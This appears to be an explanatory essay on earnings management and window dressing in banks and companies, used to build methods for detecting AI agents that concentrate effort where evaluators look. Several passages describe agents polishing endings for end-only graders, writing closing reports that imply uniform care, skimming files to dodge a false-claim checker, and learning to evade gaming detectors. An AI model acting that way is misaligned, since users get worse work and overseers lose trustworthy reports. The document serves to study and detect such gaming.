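Banks that shrink for a reporting date are shifting effort. They borrow and lend less on 31 December, and the published balance sheet is accurate for that day. It misleads only readers who take it to describe the whole year. The English hospitals that brought in extra staff for a measurement period did much the same, and in both cases some of the harm fell on customers or patients.

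Raising closing prices is misreporting because it makes the portfolio look more valuable without improving the companies in it. The tidied list of holdings is harder to classify, because the trades were real and the fund owns every stock listed. But the list is also evidence of how well the manager chose stocks during the quarter, so buying a winner after it has risen is misreporting in the sense that it makes those choices look better than they were.

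An AI agent's closing report can mislead in the same way. An agent could run one thorough check just before finishing and describe it accurately, leaving the reader to assume it had been equally careful throughout. An evaluator who only compared the report's claims with the record would find nothing wrong.

### What carries over to AI agents

The end of an agent's task resembles a reporting date if the evaluator looks only at the end and the agent can tell when it will come. In some ways the agent has more control than a bank, because it often decides when its task is finished, while a bank can't easily move the end of its financial year. The agent also usually writes the report that the evaluator reads.

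Agents also face thresholds. If a task has a pass mark, a small improvement in what the evaluator sees can greatly benefit an agent just below the mark but does nothing for one far below it. The evidence from banks suggests that researchers should look for gaming among the runs that come close to passing instead of averaging over all runs. Some training algorithms are also relative, like the G-SIB score, because they reinforce the answers that score above their group's average. When some answers in the group are polished for the evaluator, honest ones look worse by comparison.

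Agents are less likely than banks to reverse their changes after an evaluation. A bank has business to do in January, so it has a reason to undo its cuts, and researchers can use the recovery to help recognise them. Most agents stop working when the task ends, so there is no later state to compare with the final one. An agent that runs for months under regular checks would be more like a bank. If it maintained a website, for example, it could switch off slow features before a weekly speed test and switch them on again afterwards.

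Banks and AI agents differ most in how the behaviour arises. A bank's staff know the rule, can calculate what a lower score is worth and choose what to cut, so they can act before the rule costs the bank anything. In the study by Naylor and colleagues, the gap between the two groups of banks may have begun to open in 2015, a year before the requirement took effect, although it wasn't statistically significant until 2017. A policy shaped by training would usually need many scored tasks to learn the same habit. A capable agent might respond sooner if it learned during a task how the evaluator would score it.

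Banks far from a threshold had little to gain from window dressing and made no larger cuts after 2016. An agent that has learned to polish its endings, however, may do so even on tasks where it brings no advantage, because it doesn't have to work out the benefit each time. Announcing a penalty may be enough to deter a bank, but developers generally have to apply a penalty during training to change an agent's habits.

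## Earnings management by companies

Companies can manage their earnings by changing either their accounting or how they run their business. Companies listed on American stock markets report their profit every quarter. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), based on a survey of 401 financial executives and interviews with 20 more, reports that the targets that matter most to managers are the profit for the same quarter a year earlier and the average analyst forecast.

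### How profit differs from cash

Suppose a company delivers a $1,000 pump in December and the customer pays in February. Accountants count the sale in December, so December's profit includes $1,000 that the company hasn't yet received. That $1,000 is an accrual. The accounting researcher Paul Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, defines accruals as the difference between reported profit and the cash that comes in from the company's operations:

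$$\text{profit}=\text{operating cash flow}+\text{accruals}.$$

In February the company receives $1,000 in cash but makes no new sale, so the accrual is minus $1,000 and cancels December's. Accruals affect when a profit appears in the accounts, but they add up to zero over the life of the business.

Many accruals depend on estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, how long machines will last and how many products will come back under warranty. Bergstresser and Philippon (2006) note that managers have a great deal of discretion over these figures. Accrual-based earnings management means using that discretion to move profit towards a target. It can stay within the accounting rules, but it becomes fraud when managers deliberately break them.

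### Finding a missing million

Suppose the company expects to sell 100,000 pumps this quarter for $100 million and make a $9 million profit, but analysts have forecast $10 million. Each pump costs $600 to make, of which $400 is materials and labour and $200 is a share of the factory's $20 million in fixed costs.

A company can use accounting to raise this quarter's earnings, for example by lowering its estimate of the bills customers won't pay from $2 million to $1 million. The customers are no more likely to pay than before, so the other $1 million appears as a loss next quarter.

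Real earnings management changes what the company does. The company could postpone $1 million of research, which will cost $1.3 million next quarter because the team has to start again. It could also sell 4,000 pumps from stock at a 15 per cent discount to customers who would otherwise have bought them next quarter. It would then make $250 on each pump instead of the $400 it would have made by waiting.

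The effect of overproduction is less obvious. If the factory makes about 105,300 pumps, each pump's share of the fixed costs falls from $200 to $190. The company still sells only 100,000 pumps, but their recorded cost is $1 million lower. That $1 million is instead included in the recorded value of the unsold pumps. It becomes a cost next quarter, when the factory makes fewer pumps, and storage adds another $0.2 million.

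| $ million | No action | Lower estimate | Postponed research | Discounts | Overproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 | 100 | 103.4 | 100 |
| Cost of pumps sold | 60 | 60 | 60 | 62.4 | 59 |
| Research | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Unpaid bills | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other costs | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| **Profit this quarter** | **9** | **10** | **10** | **10** | **10** |
| **Profit next quarter** | **9** | **8** | **7.7** | **7.4** | **7.8** |
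| **Both quarters** | **18** | **18** | **17.7** | **17.4** | **17.8** |

Changing an accounting estimate moves profit between quarters without reducing the total, while each of the real methods, such as postponing research, loses money. A manager who lowers an estimate they believe is right is misreporting. Postponing research is effort shifting, and the resulting accounts are accurate.

If the target stays at $10 million, the company that changed its estimate will be $2 million short next quarter, and the one that offered discounts will be $2.6 million short. Most of the finance chiefs Graham and colleagues interviewed hoped growth would cover such reversals. They admitted that if business keeps getting worse, small adjustments can add up to a large loss. Cancelling the research altogether would not reduce next quarter's profit, which would return to $9 million. The cost might appear only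 years later, when the company has no new pump to sell.

### What executives said they would give up

Graham and colleagues asked executives of public companies what their companies might do, within the accounting rules, if near the end of a quarter they seemed likely to miss a profit target. About 300 answered.

| Possible action | Agreed (%) |
|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance | 79.9 |
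| Delay a new project, even at a small loss of value | 55.3 |
| Count revenue now instead of next quarter, where the rules allow either | 40.4 |
| Give customers incentives to buy more this quarter | 39.1 |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | 27.9 |
| Postpone an accounting charge | 21.3 |
| Change accounting assumptions, such as those for pensions | 7.9 |

The executives were much more willing to change how they ran the business than to change the accounts, but they may also have been more willing to admit to it. The survey took place soon after the accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, when executives did not want to appear to favor creative accounting.

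Another question asked executives about a project with an expected return of 16 per cent at a company whose capital cost 12 per cent, so the project was worth doing. It would reduce this quarter's profit by 10 cents a share. When the company would still exactly match the analysts' forecast, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 per cent on average. When it would miss the forecast by 10 cents, the average fell to 59 per cent, and the share who were certain they would go ahead fell from 45 to 18 per cent.

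These executives seem to have wanted to limit a shortfall of any size, whereas banks made their largest cuts when close to a threshold. A company bound to miss its forecast would have had no reason to reject the project if only the threshold mattered, but the average chance was 55 per cent for a company already 10 cents short and 52 per cent for one already 50 cents short.

The survey's best-known figure is that 78 per cent of respondents would sacrifice value for smoother profits. Fifty-two per cent would make a small sacrifice, 24 per cent a moderate one and 2 per cent a large one. The paper's summary describes them as admitting to "sacrificing long-term value", but the question was about what their companies would do, not what they had done. Several finance chiefs did say in interviews that they had made real sacrifices to reach a target.

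Only about one in ten people who received the survey replied, and they may not be typical. The executives also described their sacrifices without giving dollar amounts. This makes it hard to assess a stronger claim by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, that companies destroy more value by striving for profit targets than investors lost in the high-profile frauds of the time.

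The interviews help explain why missing an earnings target by a cent or two can matter so much. Investors assume that any healthy company can find the extra cent, so they take a narrow miss as a sign of hidden trouble. One finance chief compared it to seeing one cockroach and assuming there are hundreds behind the walls. As in Stein's model, honest reporting can make a company look worse than it is. Many executives believed that managing earnings was the lesser evil, and they may have been right as long as investors kept reacting this way.

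### Bonuses with a floor and a cap

Managers don't always want to report the highest possible profit. Healy studied bonus plans that pay nothing below a minimum profit and nothing extra above a maximum. If $E$ is reported profit, $L$ the floor, $U$ the cap and $p$ the percentage paid out, the most that the company can set aside for bonuses is

$$B=p\,\min\{\,U-L,\ \max(E-L,\,0)\,\}.$$

Standard Oil of California's 1980 plan set aside 2 per cent of profits above 6 per cent of invested capital.

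Suppose a plan pays a manager 2 per cent of profits between $60 million and $100 million. The manager can use accruals to move $10 million of profit between this year and next, in either direction, and expects a profit of $80 million next year before any adjustment.

| This year's profit before adjustment | Adjustment | Change in this year's bonus | Change in next year's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
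| $45 million | −$10 million | None | +$200,000 |
| $80 million | +$10 million | +$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| $110 million | −$10 million | None | +$200,000 |

At $45 million, the manager can't reach the floor this year, so they lose nothing by making a bad year look worse. Accountants call this taking a bath. At $110 million, the manager saves the surplus for later. Between the floor and the cap, the manager benefits from getting the bonus sooner and with more certainty.

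Healy tested these predictions using 1,527 yearly observations of 94 large American companies between 1930 and 1980. Changes in the value of unsold stock fitted the theory well. They added to reported profit, relative to cash, in 80 per cent of years when profit was between the limits, compared with 69 per cent of years above the cap and 59 per cent below the floor. The results for total accruals were less consistent. Under plans with no cap, accruals below the floor averaged −3.7 per cent of the company's assets, compared with −1.6 per cent above it, but they were negative slightly less often.

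Healy acknowledges that this comparison is biased. He decided which companies were below the floor by looking at their reported profits, which already included accruals. A company with low accruals for reasons other than manipulation was therefore more likely to end up in that group. His evidence about the cap is better, because he compared companies whose plans had a cap with companies that had similar cash flows but no cap. Where profits were above the cap, the companies with a cap had lower accruals in nine of ten comparisons.

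Later researchers only partly confirmed these results. According to *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* (2026), two studies appeared in 1995: Holthausen and colleagues could not replicate all of the results, and Gaver and colleagues found that managers smoothed profits instead of taking a bath. The survey also gave little support to the bath, since executives already 50 cents short of the forecast were no more willing to accept the project's costs. In the interviews, however, several finance chiefs said that large write-offs often follow a change of management, when the new team can blame the old one.

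The same executives thought their careers mattered more than their bonuses. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one said. Companies often tie bonuses to internal targets that are higher than the analysts' forecast, so executives can match the forecast and still not earn a bonus. In *Recognition Rules and Accounting-Based Compensation*, Bonham (2019) asked why bonus plans with floors and caps were still widespread despite the incentives they create.

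### Rushing to finish before the year ends

Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, found evidence in company accounts that managers used all three of the pump maker's real methods to avoid reporting an annual loss: offering temporary discounts, producing more than they needed and cutting discretionary spending, such as research and advertising.

Outsiders can't see why a manager cut the research budget, so researchers usually infer real earnings management by comparing a company's costs with those of others in its industry (Srivastava, 2019). But a company may spend less on research because it has fewer good ideas to pursue. Estimates of the damage have the same problem. *Real Activities Manipulation and Firm Valuation* found that American companies with more signs of real earnings management between 1990 and 2013 tended to have lower market values,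 but weak companies may be more likely to have both these signs and low values.

The timing of sales is another kind of evidence. Many salespeople earn a bonus for reaching an annual quota. Someone just short of it in the last week has a reason to offer a customer a discount, while someone who has already passed it may prefer to hold an order until the new year. In 1998, Oyer found that manufacturers' sales were higher at the end of the financial year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning, even after accounting for the usual seasonal pattern. Prices also varied with the financial year.

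Some of the increase may have come from people working harder, which would have benefited the company. The dip at the start of the next year suggests that they also moved sales they would have made anyway into the earlier year.

Government departments have no profit to report, but many lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the budget year. They may save in case they need the money later, then rush to spend what remains. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) tested this with US federal contracts in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* Spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, or about 9 per cent of the annual total.

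Liebman and Mahoney also had quality ratings for $130 billion of information technology projects. In the 2013 version of their paper, they report that projects bought in the last week of the year were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to have a rating below the middle of the scale. One federal agency could keep its unspent technology money for the following year, and its technology spending had no year-end rush and no fall in quality.

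A single agency may differ from the others in many ways, but the contrast supports the idea that the deadline caused the waste. A fixed end date distorted the timing and quality of these officials' work even though they were not trying to impress an evaluator.

### When smoothing informs investors

Some researchers argue that managers can make profits more informative by smoothing them. Suppose a business steadily earns $10 million a quarter, but a shipment is delayed from 31 December to 2 January, which shifts $2 million of profit into the next quarter. The unadjusted figures are $8 million and $12 million. A manager who uses accruals to report $10 million for each quarter gives investors a better idea of what the business will earn next.

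A failing business can use the same method. Suppose its quarterly profits fall from $10 million to $9 million, $8 million and then $7 million. With $3 million of reserves, it can report $10 million for each of the first three quarters, and investors can't distinguish it from the healthy business. In the fourth quarter the reserves are gone, and investors see a sudden drop to $7 million.

In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 96.9 per cent of executives preferred smooth profits to volatile ones even if the company's cash flows were the same. Only 24.3 per cent agreed that smoothness clarifies a company's true performance, while 26.0 per cent disagreed. Far more said that it makes a company seem less risky (88.7 per cent) and that it makes future profits easier to predict (79.7 per cent). Smoothing could still inform investors even if managers do it to make the company look safe. But if managers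 arrange each quarter's profit to match expectations, investors can predict the next figure without understanding the business any better.

One executive described a company that unexpectedly made $400 million by selling a business. It bought financial contracts that turned the gain into $40 million of profit in each of the next ten quarters. The company had to pay for the contracts, and they probably made its accounts less informative, because a single lucky sale now looked like regular income.

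An AI agent's report also has to leave out some noise, such as a typing error that the agent fixed a minute later. But the agent that never mentioned a possible server error after a password change left out something the programmer needed to predict how the software would behave.

### From accounting methods to real ones

In 2002 the United States responded to the Enron and WorldCom scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires senior executives to certify their companies' accounts. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) provides the best-known evidence on how the Act affected earnings management. Accrual-based earnings management increased steadily from 1987 until the Act and then declined significantly, while real earnings management declined before the Act and increased after it. Cohen and colleagues conclude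 that companies switched from accrual-based to real earnings management.

One finance chief interviewed by Graham and colleagues gave a reason for companies to switch from accounting adjustments to spending cuts. Auditors can question a company's accounting policies, but they can't easily object when it spends less on advertising.

The timing alone doesn't establish that the Act caused the change. The scandals would have made managers and auditors more cautious even without a new law. The Act also applied to listed companies in general, so researchers lacked the kind of comparison group they had in the bank studies. Pay is another possible explanation, because Cohen and colleagues found that the earlier rise in accrual-based methods coincided with a rise in share-linked pay. If pay helped cause the rise, a later change in pay could have contributed to the fall.

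Some managers also preferred the real methods long before the Act. Graham and colleagues cite a 1990 survey by Bruns and Merchant, in which managers considered it more ethical to influence profits through business decisions than through accounting. The Act may have strengthened an existing preference.

By the pump maker's figures, a successful crackdown could still be expensive. Suppose 100 such companies lower their estimates of unpaid bills until auditors stop them. If 60 then report their disappointing profit honestly and 40 turn to discounts, the crackdown costs shareholders $24 million over the two quarters. It is worthwhile only if honest accounts from the 60 are worth more than that.

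Developers could face a similar problem if they train agents against a tool that checks reports for false claims. An agent that can no longer falsely claim a complete review might open every file, read a line or two of each and accurately report that it had opened them all. The tool would find no false statement, and the user would still not know about any defects in the unread parts. To catch this, somebody would have to judge whether the agent had read enough, much as an auditor would have to judge how much advertising a company needs.

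Whether the switch makes the work worse depends on how much effort the agent had been spending on misreporting. Writing a false sentence takes an agent almost no effort, just as changing an estimate costs a company almost nothing, so an agent that pointlessly looks through files instead has less effort left for useful work. But the agent in the earlier ten-step example spent nearly half its effort on appearances. If its developers stopped it from misreporting, the true value of its work would rise from 5.6 to 7.6, even though it would still put too much effort into the last step.

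## Detecting performance aimed at the evaluation point

Checking an agent's claims can't reveal effort shifting, so detecting it requires looking at how the agent distributes its effort. Finance researchers test for similar behavior in companies by comparing reporting dates with other dates, looking for changes that reverse afterwards, counting results just above a threshold, and comparing companies that have an incentive to do it with similar ones that don't. Developers can run all four tests on agent logs, but each can raise false alarms.

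### Comparing evaluated moments with the rest

The simplest test compares quality at the moments the evaluator sees with quality in between. The bank studies did this with balance sheets. For an agent, a careful grader scores every step without knowing which ones the original evaluator saw. The developer then subtracts the average score for the unseen steps from the average for the seen ones.

An agent may do better on the evaluated step than on the others for innocent reasons. For example, the last chapter of a manual may be easier to translate, or the agent may have learned the vocabulary by then. The developer therefore needs to estimate how good the step would have been if nobody had been evaluating it.

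Accounting researchers need a similar estimate for accruals, because high accruals may mean that managers inflated profits or just that the company grew. The usual way to separate the two is the Jones model, published by the accounting researcher Jennifer Jones in 1991. As the textbook chapter *Earnings management* explains, it predicts a company's accruals from its sales growth and equipment:

$$\frac{TA_t}{A_{t-1}}=\alpha_1\frac{1}{A_{t-1}}+\alpha_2\frac{\Delta REV_t}{A_{t-1}}+\alpha_3\frac{PPE_t}{A_{t-1}}+\varepsilon_t .$$

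Here $TA_t$ is total accruals in year $t$, $A_{t-1}$ is the company's assets a year earlier, $\Delta REV_t$ is the growth in sales, and $PPE_t$ is the original cost of its property and equipment. Sales growth usually raises accruals because more customers have yet to pay. Equipment lowers them because it loses value each year without any cash leaving the company. Researchers estimate the three coefficients from the company's other years, use them to predict accruals for the suspect year, and call the difference between actual and predicted accruals "abnormal accruals".

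Suppose a company has $100 million of assets and $60 million of equipment, and its sales grew by $20 million. If accruals normally rise by 10 cents for each dollar of sales growth and fall by 5 cents for each dollar of equipment, the company's accruals should be about −$1 million, ignoring the small first term. If it reports accruals of $2 million, the abnormal part is $3 million, or 3 per cent of its assets.

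Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney tested this model and four others in 1995. They applied the models to randomly chosen company-years, to years of extreme performance, to years in which they had added a known amount of manipulation, and to cases where the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had taken action. The textbook chapter repeats part of this work with 1,000 companies. A test that allows 5 per cent false alarms should flag about 5 per cent of randomly chosen years, but the Jones model flagged 7.8 per cent for inflated profits and 9.4 per cent for deflated ones. One likely reason is that a model fits the years used to estimate it better than it fits a new year. The simple version of the test does not correct for this, but Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney did.

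Even so, all five models raised too many false alarms among companies with extreme results. In *Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures*, Kothari, Leone and Wasley therefore recommend comparing each company with another that performed similarly. In *The effects of firm growth*, Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh blame many false alarms on growth, particularly in quarterly data, because a fast-growing company has good reasons to hold more stock and give customers more credit.

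The models also miss most manipulation of a realistic size. In the textbook's tests, they generally detected well under half of cases where the manipulation was less than 10 per cent of assets. The contact lens maker Bausch & Lomb shipped large quantities to distributors in the last two weeks of its 1993 financial year and wrongly counted them as sales. According to the SEC, this overstated its profit by at least $17.6 million, or 11 per cent. That was about 0.7 per cent of the company's assets, so the Jones model would probably have missed it.

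Predicting normal accruals better doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003) added the previous year's accruals and the following year's sales growth to a version of the model. This raised the share of variation explained from 9 to 20 per cent, but the expanded model was no better at picking out 48 cases of manipulation identified by the SEC.

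A developer who predicts the normal quality of an agent's steps from their difficulty and position should expect similar errors. Unusual tasks will look suspicious, and small shifts in effort will be invisible in a single run. Averaging over many runs makes these shifts much easier to detect. If gaming raises the quality of final steps by half a point, and that quality has a standard deviation of about 2 points across runs, the shift would be almost impossible to detect in one run. The average over 400 runs has a standard error of 0.1 points, so the shift would be clear. The developer would then know that the policy favours endings, but still couldn't tell which runs to distrust.

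### Looking for a reversal

Behaviour aimed at an evaluation often stops when the evaluation is over. Banks grow again in January, and inflated share prices fall the next morning. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna found that companies with high abnormal accruals went on to have lower profits and share returns. To measure a reversal, we can compare the evaluated moment with the average of the moments before and after it:

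$$R=Q_{\text{evaluated}}-\tfrac12\,(Q_{\text{before}}+Q_{\text{after}}).$$

If an agent maintains a website whose pages load in 3 seconds on ordinary days and 2 seconds on the day of the weekly speed test, $R$ is −1 second. If loading times fall steadily from 3 seconds to 2 to 1, $R$ is zero, because steady improvement is not a reversal.

When an agent stops at the end of its task, the developer has to set up a later check. The developer can rerun the finished program on a clean machine a week later, which would expose a program that worked only because the agent had left a stored answer on the original machine. The developer can also give the agent more work in the same environment and see whether it undoes any of its earlier work.

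Some reversals are legitimate, such as when an agent pauses other jobs while it moves a database and restarts them afterwards. Chance can also produce apparent reversals if the developer examines only runs with impressive endings. Suppose the quality of an agent's steps is normally distributed, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. The best tenth of its evaluated steps will average about 7.75, and the steps that follow them will average 6, although the agent did nothing different. The developer can avoid this error by choosing runs before looking at their scores.

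The test also misses gaming that the agent never reverses, such as a false report it leaves uncorrected or work in the middle of a task that it neglected and has no reason to return to.

### Counting results just above a threshold

If managers turn small losses into small profits, there should be too few companies just below zero profit and too many just above it. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, looked for this pattern among American companies between 1976 and 1994. They divided each company's profit by its market value at the start of the year to compare companies of different sizes, then counted the companies in each half-per-cent interval.

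Without manipulation, the counts should change gradually from one interval to the next. Burgstahler and Dichev therefore took the average of the two neighbouring intervals as the expected count. If $n_i$ is the number of companies in interval $i$, $N$ is the total and $p_i=n_i/N$, the test statistic is

$$z_i=\frac{n_i-\tfrac12(n_{i-1}+n_{i+1})}{\sqrt{Np_i(1-p_i)+\tfrac14N(p_{i-1}+p_{i+1})(1-p_{i-1}-p_{i+1})}} .$$

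A value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance. There were unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. There were also unusually few small decreases in profit and unusually many small increases.

Burgstahler and Dichev found evidence that companies used both operating cash flow and working capital, such as stock and unpaid bills, to report an increase. They offered two possible motives. Lenders, suppliers and customers may rely on a simple rule, such as whether a company made a profit, or people may feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, as prospect theory holds. The gap was weaker among companies with a poor recent record, which probably had less to gain from one small profit.

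The same calculation works for agents that have to reach a pass mark. Suppose 2,000 runs include these results, with a pass mark of 70:

| Score | 66–67 | 68–69 | 70–71 | 72–73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 60 | 150 | 110 |

The 68–69 interval has 65 fewer runs than the average of 125 for its neighbours ($z = -6.1$). The 70–71 interval has 65 more than expected ($z = 4.9$). Something unusual is happening at the pass mark, but these numbers don't identify the cause or the runs responsible.

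### The dispute over the missing losses

Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, objected that researchers' own methods could produce the gap. Dividing earnings by market value can produce it if investors value loss-making companies less. Suppose one company earns 5 cents a share and its shares cost $20, while another loses 5 cents a share and its shares cost $4. The profit is 0.25 per cent of the share price, which puts it in the first interval above zero. The loss is 1.25 per cent, which puts it in the third interval below zero. Both results are 5 cents from zero, but dividing by share price places the loss further from zero than the profit.

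The choice of companies can also distort the chart. If researchers use only companies that analysts follow, and analysts ignore more companies with small losses than with small profits, the sample will leave out some of the small losses that companies reported. When Durtschi and Easton counted profits in dollars or in cents per share, the gap at zero disappeared.

Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that these charts had hidden a real gap because Durtschi and Easton had used $100,000 intervals for companies of every size. A company worth $7.5 million, typical of the smallest quarter, can rarely move its profit that far, so most of the companies in the interval just below zero could not have raised their profit above zero. Companies worth about $2 billion, typical of the largest quarter, can move their profit much further, so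 the losses missing from their chart are spread over many intervals. The smallest companies also dominated the combined chart, because their profits are nearly always close to zero.

Burgstahler and Chuk used about 150,000 yearly results from 1990 to 2009 and adjusted the profit intervals to company size, from $20,000 for the smallest quarter of companies to $2.5 million for the largest. They found clear gaps in the three larger quarters without dividing profit by anything. The test was inconclusive for the smallest quarter because the most common result there was a tiny profit. The highest point of any distribution exceeds the average of its neighbours, so the test can't distinguish a natural peak from manipulation.

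They also found irregularities at other round numbers in earnings per share. Of the ten multiples of 10 cents up to a dollar, seven had significantly too few companies just below them, and nine had significantly too many at or just above them. Differences between profitable and loss-making companies can't explain these irregularities, because the companies on both sides of each multiple are profitable.

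Burgstahler and Chuk still had to choose their intervals, and different choices can give different answers. Lahr (2014), in *An improved test for earnings management using kernel density estimation*, uses repeated resampling to make this choice less arbitrary. Degiannakis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *An alternative approach to detect earnings management to meet or beat benchmarks*, avoid intervals by comparing the data with a smoothed version of the same data. They found gaps at zero whether or not they scaled profits.

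Other replies keep the method the same and change the incentive. Jorgensen, Lee and Rock (2014), in *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling*, used matched pairs to avoid the selection problem. Donelson and colleagues studied companies that faced lawsuits and later corrected their accounts. Degiannakis and colleagues report that the original figures had gaps but the corrected figures for the same companies had none. This is strong evidence that manipulation can create a gap, although companies caught misstating their profits aren't typical.

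Gilliam and colleagues found that the gap vanished after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, although the supposed distortions from scaling and selection had not changed, which looked like good evidence that manipulation caused the gap. But Degiannakis and colleagues found a gap in data from 2000 to 2020 and suggest that Gilliam and colleagues had too few companies to detect it. The 2000 to 2020 data begin two years before the Act, so the two results don't conflict completely.

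It is also unclear how companies cross the threshold. If they do it with accruals, those with small profits should have higher abnormal accruals than those with small losses. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna found that abnormal accruals were similarly high in both groups. The gap between the number of companies with small profits and the number with small losses didn't shrink even among companies whose abnormal accruals had lowered their profits. Either accruals aren't the main cause or the Jones model is too imprecise to show that they are.

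Degiannakis and colleagues reached a different conclusion because the gap disappeared when they subtracted abnormal accruals from profits. But subtracting any imprecise estimate scatters companies across the chart and can blur a gap whatever its cause. So the evidence that managers' incentives contribute to the gap is stronger than the evidence about the methods they use.

Developers can also create false gaps in the scores. A rubric with ten criteria can give scores of 60, 70 and 80 per cent, and one with 20 criteria can also give 65 and 75. If a developer combines results from both rubrics, there will be no scores of 68 or 69 but many of 70, even if no agent games anything. Deleting failed runs, or repeating those that nearly passed, also removes results from just below the pass mark.

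Tracking cases that are just short of a target before the evaluation point can help detect performance aimed at it. Degiannakis and colleagues describe a study by Kerstein and Rai of companies whose profit or loss was close to zero after three quarters. Compared with a control group, a high proportion ended the year with a small profit instead of a small loss. A developer could similarly score unfinished runs shortly before the end and see what the agent does when it is two points short of the target. This gives the developer specific runs to inspect, which a gap in the final scores does not.

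### Comparing tasks with different incentives

The most informative comparisons in finance are between similar companies or banks with different amounts to gain from performing well at the evaluation point. Developers have an advantage because they can assign this incentive at random.

In an invented example, an agent performs 200 ten-step tasks. A random half go to graders who see every step, and the rest go to graders who see only the last two. The agent learns from its instructions which kind of grader it has for each task. Independent scorers then rate every step from 0 to 10 without knowing which kind the agent expected.

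| | Steps 1–8 (average) | Steps 9–10 (average) | Late minus early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders see everything | 6.8 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| Graders see only the end | 5.9 | 7.8 | 1.9 |

Late steps are better even when graders see everything, perhaps because the agent has learned from the earlier ones. The difference in differences removes this ordinary improvement:

$$D=(7.8-5.9)-(7.2-6.8)=1.5 .$$

End-only grading therefore widened the gap between late and early steps by 1.5 points. If the gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is

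$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{100}+\frac{2^2}{100}}\approx 0.28,$$

and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.95 to 2.05.

This calculation assumes that the gap would have been the same in both groups if the graders had seen the same steps. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable. It would be doubtful if the developer had used end-only grading for the longest tasks, where the early steps might be harder anyway. The calculation also assumes that the agent has the same time and tools in both groups, and that work on one task doesn't affect another.

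The scorers must use the same scale for early and late steps and not know which group a step came from, so the developer should remove any text that reveals the grading. Scores near 10 would also be a problem, because an almost perfect step has little room to improve.

Finally, the test works only if the agent responds to what it learns about its graders. An agent that polishes every ending out of habit will do so in both groups, and $D$ will be zero. A zero result therefore would not rule out this behavior. To detect a habit that came from training, researchers would need the training experiment proposed earlier.

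### Moving the evaluation point

A developer can restart an agent from the same saved state, which no one can do with a company. The developer can then move the evaluation to a different time and check whether the agent's good work moves with it.

Suppose the developer runs a ten-step task 50 times with an announced evaluation after step 10, and another 50 times with the evaluation after step 5. The agent completes all ten steps in both versions. In an invented result, step 5 averages 6 and step 10 averages 8 when the evaluation comes after step 10. When it comes after step 5, these averages are 8 and 6.5. The average gain from being the evaluated step is

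$$\tfrac12\,[(8-6)+(8-6.5)]=1.75 .$$

Step 10 is the last step in both versions, so its position can't explain why the work there got worse. The developer needs many runs of each version because an agent's work varies even from the same starting point. The task's steps should also be useful separately, because an agent that has to deliver a working program after step 5 may sensibly do some jobs earlier. An agent that recognises the unusual announcement as a test may behave better than it normally would.

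Another check is to score the same trajectory with and without its closing message, which tests the evaluator instead of the agent. Advani's version, described earlier, removed closing messages to see whether AI judges became more accurate. Developers can also use the change in score to choose runs for inspection, since a run whose score drops sharply without its closing message may have little else to support it. They should leave the final files and database in place, because removing real work along with the message would make any agent look worse.

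The most direct check compares each claim in the report with the logs, as FaithDetector does. This can establish that a particular report is false, which none of the statistical tests can do, but it requires logs that the agent couldn't alter. Advani's simpler word-based detectors can help decide which runs to check first.

### Gaming or finishing the job

Good workers often finish by proofreading, rerunning the tests and explaining what they have done. An agent that spends its last hour correcting terms throughout a manual is still improving the early chapters. Scorers should therefore judge the final version of each chapter, not the version the agent had when it first moved on.

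People also work harder when they are close to a target. Marathon runners' finishing times bunch just ahead of round numbers, and those times are real. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna similarly suggest that employees may try harder when their company has a clear goal, such as avoiding a loss. A cluster of results just above a threshold could therefore come from extra effort or from manipulation, and the cluster alone isn't enough to tell which.

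The value of extra work at the end depends on whether it is real and what the agent gave up to do it. In the invented difference-in-differences example, end-only grading improved the last two steps by 0.6 points each, a total gain of 1.2, but made the first eight worse by 0.9 each, a total loss of 7.2. The user ended up 6 points worse off, whatever the agent intended.

If the early steps had stayed at 6.8 and the late ones had risen to 8.7, $D$ would still have been 1.5, but the user would have gained 3 points. There would be nothing to correct unless the improvement had a drawback the scorers didn't measure, such as using far more computing time. Developers should look at all four averages before treating a large difference as gaming.

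### When the test becomes a target

If developers subtract points from every run that a test flags for gaming, the agent can raise its score either by gaming less or by gaming in ways the test doesn't detect, and training reinforces both.

Suppose an agent games 20 of every 100 runs, and a test flags 80 per cent of the gamed runs and 5 per cent of the rest. The test flags 20 runs, and only 5 per cent of the runs that pass are gamed. After training against the test, the agent games 15 of every 100 runs, but the test catches only 10 per cent of them.

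| Per 100 runs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed | 20 | 15 |
| Flagged | 20 | 5.75 |
| Share of passing runs that are gamed | 5% | 14% |

In this example, the number of flagged runs has fallen by 71 per cent, but gaming has fallen by only a quarter. Passing the test has also become much weaker evidence of honest work, and the developer can no longer use the test to measure how much the training helped.

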